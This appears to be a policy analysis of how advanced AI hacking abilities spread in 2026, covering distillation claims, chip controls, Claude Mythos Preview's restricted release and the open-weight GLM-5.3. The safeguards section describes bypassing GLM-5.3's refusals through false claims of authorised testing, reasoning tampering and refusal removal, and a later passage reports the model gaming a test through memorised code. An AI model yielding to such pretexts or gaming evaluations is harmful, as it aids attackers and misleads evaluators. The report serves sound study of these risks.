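Most claims about unauthorised distillation come from the American companies whose models were the alleged targets. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It acknowledged that distillation is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models, but complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and evaded its regional restrictions. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

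The alleged volume is large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected around 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while DeepSeek's distillation of R1 used about 4 billion.

US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some credited the model's own technical innovations. After several US agencies issued a joint advisory in September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson also called distillation a common practice that American companies use, as quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run Global Times. This defense of distillation is separate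 from the denial, and neither establishes what the companies did.

On 30 September OpenAI made its own accusation of distillation against Moonshot (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation. Later reports, based largely on anonymous sources, alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No one has published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm this.

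Resemblance between two models is weak evidence that one was trained on the other's outputs. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and on that basis DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek's.

At least one developer has very likely distilled a rival's model without permission, since the method is cheap, effective and well known. It is unknown how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model. The accusers have the account records, but they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and records of questions and answers can't show how much training on the answers improved a model.

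Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. According to the sources behind the Astra reports, the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If that is right, one company's safeguards protect its own model but do little to slow the spread of a capability while a comparable model stays easy to query.

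### What chip controls can delay

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much compute Chinese developers can buy. Under the catch-up formula, halving a follower's compute adds roughly ln 2 / ln g years to its wait, or about eight months if g is 3, five if g is 6 and three if g is 16. Controls would have to cut compute very deeply to delay a capability by years.

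DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can do under these limits. Epoch AI reports that the model's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The comparison leaves out earlier experiments, which usually use more compute than the final run.

The controls still seem to matter, though nobody can observe how far Chinese models would trail American ones without them. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought it unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Tang Jie, who heads Z.AI, has said the gap may be widening. Chinese companies can partly escape the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad.

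Chip controls slow the training of new models and limit how many people a company can serve. They don't stop anyone from downloading weights that another developer has published.

### Secrecy, stolen weights and the decision to publish

Secrecy slows the spread of a capability by making followers repeat experiments that the leader has already done. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy works less well once the product is on sale, as the quick imitation of o1 suggests, because users can see what the method achieves and rivals know roughly which approaches to try.

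A thief who copies a model's weights skips training and catches up immediately. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft from a leading developer, so how much good security has slowed the spread of capabilities can't be measured. The delay that security provides depends on how long rivals would otherwise take to match the model, which could be four months or several years.

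Public access to a capability depends heavily on whether any developer that has it publishes its model weights. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models, but by 2026 the company was moving towards closed ones. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Baidu moved towards openness and published its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success. It takes only one company publishing its weights to make a capability downloadable, so Meta's retreat did little to slow diffusion while Chinese developers were releasing models that were as strong or stronger.

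### Biology and software

Limits on compute do little to slow the spread of specialised biological tools. Pilz and colleagues note that the original AlphaFold took about 10^20 calculations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They warn that programs predicting how viruses interact with their hosts could also need little compute, yet help someone develop a biological weapon. The academics who nearly matched AlphaFold 2 used 64 chips, which a university can afford, so export controls aimed at huge data centres would hardly affect such a project.

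In 2023, Pilz and colleagues did not think data was yet a constraint on general-purpose language models, though they cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026. Limited data is more likely to slow the spread of capabilities in specialised fields, where performance often depends on good data that few people have. For example, whoever controls measurements of dangerous pathogens can withhold them, and a developer trying to catch up can't make up for the missing data just by buying chips.

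Turning a biological design into a physical thing also takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, much of which people learn by doing the work rather than from written instructions. An AI model may help with some of this, but downloading one doesn't supply the rest. Unlike the specialised tools, general-purpose models that give advice on biology need frontier-scale training, so they face the same limits on chips as any other large model.

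Hacking ability faces fewer obstacles to its spread after a model is released. It relies on computer code, which is plentiful and mostly public, and it produces more code, which works as soon as someone runs it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Unwritten skill matters mostly before release, because few teams have mastered training a large model across thousands of chips, while using the finished model takes far less expertise. Most of the useful obstacles to the spread of hacking ability therefore come before anyone publishes the weights.

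## Did the restricted abilities of Claude Mythos Preview reach the public?

Some of Claude Mythos Preview's restricted abilities reached the public in under five months. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that the company instead gave selected organisations the model for defensive work through Project Glasswing. By about the end of August, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned known browser flaws into working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview did, though it was probably still worse at long, multi-stage attacks.

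### What Anthropic held back

A hacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw that leaves a program open to misuse) and then write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found much better support for the claim about writing exploits than for the one about finding vulnerabilities.

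Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing participants received a much stronger one. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models.

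Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for running Anthropic's models, and its participants included Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that the company expected other models to gain the same abilities and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start. The defenders used that head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

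Anthropic could control who used Mythos Preview, but not what its rivals built. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* describes Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, available only to vetted organisations.

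### What small models could already do

The security start-up AISLE questioned whether Anthropic had anything unusual to restrict. It reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had given those models the relevant code, which someone looking for an unknown flaw would first have to find.

Recognising a flaw in an isolated piece of code is only part of finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), one of which has a dangerous flaw. A small model might flag that function every time, but if it also flags 5% of the sound ones, its user will have about 500 false alarms to check along with the real flaw.

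Small models could still be useful for this, because they are cheap and many people can search different parts of a program at once. Epoch AI concluded that AI models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before April. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Its skill at writing exploits helps with both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

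The strongest evidence against Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier tools came from curl, widely used and heavily audited software for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. The number of vulnerabilities reported by Glasswing participants and other large organisations rose sharply in April and May, but so did spending on finding them. Epoch AI could not tell how many of those flaws an older model would have found on the same budget.

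Bolder claims followed in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that AISLE said its system already outperformed Mythos in several tests. The Chinese security firm 360 said its Tulongfeng system had matched Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. CNA noted that nobody had independently verified 360's claim. Both firms were describing products built around models, so even if they were right, the public couldn't get the same ability just by downloading a model.

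### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The model cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that this worried security researchers. But CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 only matched the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before Mythos Preview.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came closer. In the July test, UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route to the goal. Still, the result meant that a model whose weights were about to be published could sometimes take over a small, weakly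 defended network once someone had given it initial access.

Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how close it gets to making V8 run any code an attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% without reaching the final stage on any flaw, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

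### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would have access in the meantime. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. But it objected to a few closed-model companies controlling advanced defensive tools, and wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have them too.

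Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. The delay gave Z.ai time to test and strengthen the safeguards, but Z.ai could not enforce them on downloaded copies.

GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai did not need to repeat the most expensive stage of training. According to Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor*, the improvement came from about a month of expanded post-training on long tasks, some of which Z.ai designed to teach the model to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai said it was surprised by how much the model's cyber skills improved, especially at the later stages of an attack. It published the following scores.

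| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a described flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai used the CyberGym score to argue that GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities. The score is weaker evidence than it looks because CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and asks it to make the program crash, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw unaided. Epoch AI also suspected in June that the leading models had already reached the test's practical maximum. On the harder tests, GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 but well short of Mythos 5.

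### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

Anthropic published its own comparison on 29 September, using the older Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

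√(2 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. A gap of this size could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that either model was better. It also covers only one component of one browser.

GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4% of Anthropic's own set of 100 exploit-writing tasks, and Mythos Preview at 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are open like GLM-5.3, scored zero, as did GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

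Anthropic also asked security researchers to work with GLM-5.3. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. The model worked for about a day, and the session took less than an hour of a researcher's time. This is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws as well as exploit known ones. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or whether someone without the researchers' expertise could get the same result.

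Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers or governments see open models as dangerous. Tom's Hardware suggested that the report might reflect hostility to open models among closed-model companies that were losing business to them, though it called this speculation. Z.ai was promoting GLM-5.3, so it also had a reason to present the model as highly capable. The two companies' agreement about the model's strength is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their interests were opposed.

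Japan's AI Safety Institute provided a useful independent check, though it nearly reached the opposite conclusion. On 2 October it had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 in the same way, and the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute changed three settings that affected how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the same changes.

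The corrected score is 52% of the maximum, close to the 54% that Z.ai claimed. With one attempt at each flaw, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight, Claude Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute ran the submitted code to confirm that it worked, but only against V8, without the other protections of a real browser. All 41 flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included fixes or even exploits for them.

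Results from different ExploitBench tests are hard to compare. In July, the leading closed models averaged 20 full exploits out of 41, a much higher rate than Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. The July group may have included stronger models, or the testers may have used a more helpful set-up. Anthropic's comparison is a better guide to the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview because it tested both.

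### How well the safeguards held

GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic's testers made an openly malicious request. When they falsely presented the request as authorised security testing, it complied 64% of the time. Tampering with its reasoning raised this to 92%, and a copy with its refusals removed complied every time. Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, which outsiders can't copy and modify.

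These percentages measure how often the model cooperated in a simulation. Anthropic did not run the code the model wrote in those tests, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic*, so the percentages don't show how many attacks would have worked.

Several developers released modified versions within days of the launch, so an attacker could download one instead of paying to remove the refusals. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove them, and Tom's Hardware argued that cost may be the biggest obstacle for criminals.

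Running the full model privately is still expensive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 700 billion for the base model. Either would be far too large for an ordinary computer. Tom's Hardware priced a rented cluster of eight suitable chips at about $30 an hour, and estimated that generating 100 million tokens on it would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

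Paying a company to host the model is much cheaper. Japan's AI Safety Institute estimated the usage fees for its test at about $17 per flaw. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. But a host can monitor and ban its customers, so an attacker who wants to avoid that has to pay for private hardware or find a host that doesn't monitor them.

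### Four months behind or seven

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Kumari notes that the American models in the comparison included some that only vetted users could access. GLM-5.3 launched in August, four months after Mythos Preview appeared in April.

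Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months would instead place GLM-5.3 at the level of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. The difference of two or three months matters more than it might seem, because Mythos Preview was a large jump and earlier models could rarely write a complete exploit.

Part of the conflict may come from what "months behind" is measured against. In July, CAISI compared models with a trend line fitted to leading American ones. If it did the same in September, its estimate means that GLM-5.3 had reached the trend's level for April. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in April on Epoch AI's index. CAISI's figure could therefore be right even if GLM-5.3 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview.

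The two organisations also tested different mixes of skills. CAISI used four benchmarks. GLM-5.3 solved 40.4% of the tasks on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz, according to IlSoftware.it. In June, Epoch AI's broader index also included simulated networks, web attacks and a test of defensive work. Because Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, the model may have caught up faster on related tests than on others.

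The security firm Irregular found evidence of this unevenness. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks in which each stage depended on earlier ones. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

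Mythos Preview probably did better than GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 scenarios at least once, so its average success rate was at most 23%, and probably lower because it may have failed some runs of those three. The comparison is rough because the set of scenarios may have changed between tests, but it supports Epoch AI's view that GLM-5.3 hadn't caught up in all areas.

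Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws. It had planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs for the model to find, and memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed. This wouldn't help with a flaw that had always been in the program, unless the model had also seen a corrected version. In some runs the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing. Memorisation can't easily explain the discovery of previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's session.

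Epoch AI might also have overestimated the lag. In the first Japanese test, an unsuitable set-up badly understated GLM-5.3's ability, and any broad index that includes such results will place the model too far behind. It isn't clear whether this affected Epoch AI's estimate.

The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known browser flaws, but not at cyber work in general. Someone who already knew of a suitable flaw could use GLM-5.3 instead of the restricted model to write an exploit for it.

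### What the public still lacked

Some of the abilities associated with Mythos Preview were already available elsewhere in April, when small open models could recognise some flaws in code that someone had picked out for them. The ability to write exploits clearly spread after that, reaching a downloadable model by about the end of August. GLM-5.3 also found unknown flaws when experts directed it, but no comparison establishes that it did so as reliably as Mythos Preview.

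There is less evidence that the ability to carry out long attacks had spread. By June, Mythos Preview had completed a second AISI network simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Every other model AISI had tried had failed all ten. CAISI's four benchmarks for GLM-5.3 did not include this simulation. Kimi K3 had completed the other network simulation once, and GLM-5.3 had completed three scenarios. These results show that open models had some of this ability, but not that they could use it as consistently as Mythos Preview.

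Closed models had also improved. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* says another leading closed model scored twelve out of twelve. These tests were not identical to GLM-5.3's. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, vetted organisations could already use Mythos 5, which by Z.ai's own figures completed almost twice as many exploits as GLM-5.3 in six hours.

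## What does delaying public access achieve, and for whom?

Delaying public access gives people time to prepare for a capability before most attackers have it. How much they gain depends on how soon attackers find a substitute and how quickly defenders use their access to put protections in place. In 2026, some large software makers gained a lot from early access to Claude Mythos Preview, while many small software projects and operators of industrial equipment probably gained little.

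### The case for buying time

In the months before a restricted capability becomes public, software makers can fix the flaws that attackers would look for, organisations can install the fixes, and governments can plan for emergencies. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", and Bernardi and others have written about the broader idea of "societal adaptation" to advanced AI. On this argument, a restriction that everyone expects to fail eventually can still be worthwhile if it lasts until the preparations are done.

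Delaying public access helps only if someone uses the extra time. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended that the US government pay for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, set up a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment, and fund the public bodies that help others install fixes. It also recommended that developers prevent more flaws while writing their programs, because one repair at the source can spare thousands of organisations from having to act.

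Some people would put all the effort into defence. An article in Lawfare argued that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, because trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors will fail. That is a good reason not to rely on restriction forever. But strengthening defences takes time, so preparing this way is compatible with a temporary delay.

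### Delay only works on people without a substitute

Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model only delays people who can't get an adequate substitute. A state agency or an organised criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small organisation trying to protect itself often has none of these options. Withholding can therefore delay the defender longer than the attacker.

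Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. This means that the chance of finding one next week is the same however long the group has already been looking. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt).

In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute (λ = 0.95), and ordinary defenders wait about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). After one year of restriction, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. If the developer had released the model at the start, both groups would have a 100% chance of access. Restriction therefore lowers the defenders' chance of access by 50 percentage points and the attackers' by only 39.

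The same result holds for access over the whole future, with later years counting for less. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey acknowledges that this follows easily from the assumptions. The rates in the example are illustrative, not measured, so they don't show that attackers actually are faster.

Commey's basic model assumes constant, independent rates, which suits theft, since a theft could happen in any week, better than the publication of weights. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, attackers and defenders got the same substitute on the same day, and the model doesn't include such shared events. It also treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but GLM-5.3 was probably adequate for writing browser exploits and inadequate for long attacks.

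### The race between protection and attack

A developer can give selected defenders access to a model before releasing it to everyone. This helps only if a defender finishes deploying protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of m per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of s per year, and the public release comes after t years. The probability density for a defender finishing at time x is m e^(−mx), and the chance that the attacker still has no substitute at that time is e^(−sx). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole head start gives

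P = ∫₀ᵗ m e^(−mx) e^(−sx) dx = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if there is never a public release. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the release date.

If defenders take six months on average, m is 2. If s is 0.95 and the head start is half a year, P is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52%. If attackers are as fast as defenders, s is also 2 and P falls to about 43%. The last column of the table gives the results for defenders who take only a month on average.

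| Time until public release | m = 2, s = 0.95 | m = 2, s = 2 | m = 12, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7% | 7% | 36% |
| Six months | 52% | 43% | 86% |
| One year | 64% | 49% | 86% |
| No public release | 68% | 50% | 86% |

When attackers are fast, extending defenders' head start from six months to a year raises their chance of success by only six percentage points. Getting defenders to deploy within one month instead of six doubles that chance. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested fixes and protected systems, rather than to a length of time.

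Most organisations could have done very little in the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights.

Mythos Preview had no scheduled public release, so the date that mattered was the arrival of a substitute. A substitute for writing browser exploits took about 143 days to arrive. If attackers find a substitute at a constant rate with that average wait, a defender who needs six months on average has a 44% chance of finishing first. If the substitute is certain to arrive exactly on day 143, the chance is 54%. The constant-rate figure is lower because it allows for an attacker finding a substitute in the first few weeks.

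### Why the formulas don't decide whether to release

Both results leave out opportunistic attackers, who would never steal a model or build their own but would use one that was free and easy to get. They have almost no chance of finding a substitute while the model is restricted, so a public release gives them nearly its full benefit. A release could help ordinary defenders more than it helps spies and still do harm overall if enough amateurs take up hacking.

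Attackers may also benefit more than defenders from the same model. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Releasing it then adds slightly more to the attackers' expected capability after a year than to the defenders'. A full comparison would also have to include the benefits of openness outside security and the drawback that released weights can't be recalled.

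Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

- Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them.
- A head start followed by release came out best in 31%.
- Permanent control came out best in 18%.
- Release with minimal restrictions came out best in 7%.

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't the probabilities that each policy is right. Permanent control won in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

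Nobody has measured the most important quantities, which include the time a sophisticated attacker needs to get an adequate substitute, the time defenders need to turn access into deployed protection, and the number of people who would attack only if a model were public. The measured lag between closed and open models can't serve as an estimate of any of these, because an attacker may steal a closed model before an open one appears, or take months to make use of an open model after its release.

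### What early access did for Firefox

Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how many they had fixed by the time GLM-5.3 came out. The number fixed can be far lower than the number found. Z.ai said its work with Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *Z.ai’s New GLM-5.3 AI Model Promise To Be Good at Cybersecurity*. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was still notifying projects about the rest.

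Mozilla's results are easier to interpret because they count fixes. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that one browser release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla thought an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen, so the gain was mainly in speed.

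Mythos Preview may not account for all of the change. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes it both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Mozilla's developers had begun in February with Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model, and might have found some of the same bugs by continuing with it.

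By autumn, an open model could still break into Firefox. The browser's code is public, so anyone who reads the changes can see a security fix, sometimes before the update reaches users. An attacker who works out what the fix repairs can target people who don't have it yet. In a study published on 29 October, Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3 could do this.

In *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since. The model built a working attack on all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of someone who only visited a web page. Every attack also used the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it.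 At least one serious vulnerability had therefore survived six months of Mozilla's work with a restricted model that was at least as capable as GLM-5.3.

The same approach failed against Chrome even after the researchers spent about $100,000, though a stronger model might succeed. The Firefox result also came from a controlled test with no real victims. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

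Closed models had already shown a similar ability. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits across 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic's public models could also build some when their safeguards were switched off. GLM-5.3 made this kind of attack available to people Anthropic would have refused or banned.

### When a fix helps the attacker

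A head start leads to more fixes, but attackers can use each published fix to work out where to look. The value of the head start therefore depends on how soon users install the updates. Firefox had six releases in under six weeks, or about one a week, which is fast, but GLM-5.3 needed at most two days.

Industrial operators are much slower to install security updates. IAPS cites a survey of 150 of them in which only 15% did so at least once a month. Nearly half mentioned a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about interrupting operations. Some equipment is so old that its maker no longer provides fixes. For these operators, finding a flaw early may do little good even if the software maker responds the same day.

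Attackers have become faster at exploiting vulnerabilities. According to data that IAPS cites, the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The latest figure may exaggerate the change because it leaves out recently disclosed flaws that attackers will exploit later.

### "Black October"

In the second half of October 2026, so many serious vulnerabilities and attacks became public that security practitioners began calling the month "Black October". The largest scare concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language is known. On 20 October, its maintainers announced that they would release an emergency fix for two flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. The US National Security Agency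 urged website owners to install the fix immediately or go offline until they could.

Defenders had found these flaws first, using closed models. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the company Calif used OpenAI's frontier models as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, while Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. People had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004, but researchers hadn't been able to make one work.

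Early access to strong models had put defenders ahead, but they lost most of that lead within a day. The maintainers gave website owners 18 hours to prepare before the fix was released, but someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the vulnerability, and others used AI to work out how to exploit it. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. Volunteers were doing much of the repair work, and the first official fix didn't cover older versions of PHP.

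How much damage followed is uncertain. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, said that attempts to exploit the flaws had risen from thousands to millions and that he had seen anecdotal evidence of successful break-ins. But the security firm Hunt.io said that the criminals it tracked seemed to have failed to build a working tool by the afternoon of 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*.

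The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of harm. Google's researchers found that AI had doubled the monthly rate of disclosures during the year, and Microsoft released a single update for more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude. But Curl's lead developer argued that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. When a defender discloses and fixes a flaw, attackers also have one fewer to find, so part of the October wave may have been the adaptation that early access was meant to produce.

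### Which attacks involved open models

The evidence that GLM-5.3 was to blame for Black October is weak, even though its weights had come out less than two months earlier. Closed models found the PHP flaws, and apparently many of those in Microsoft's update. The Epoch AI study shows what an open model could do to Firefox, but it does not show that criminals were doing it.

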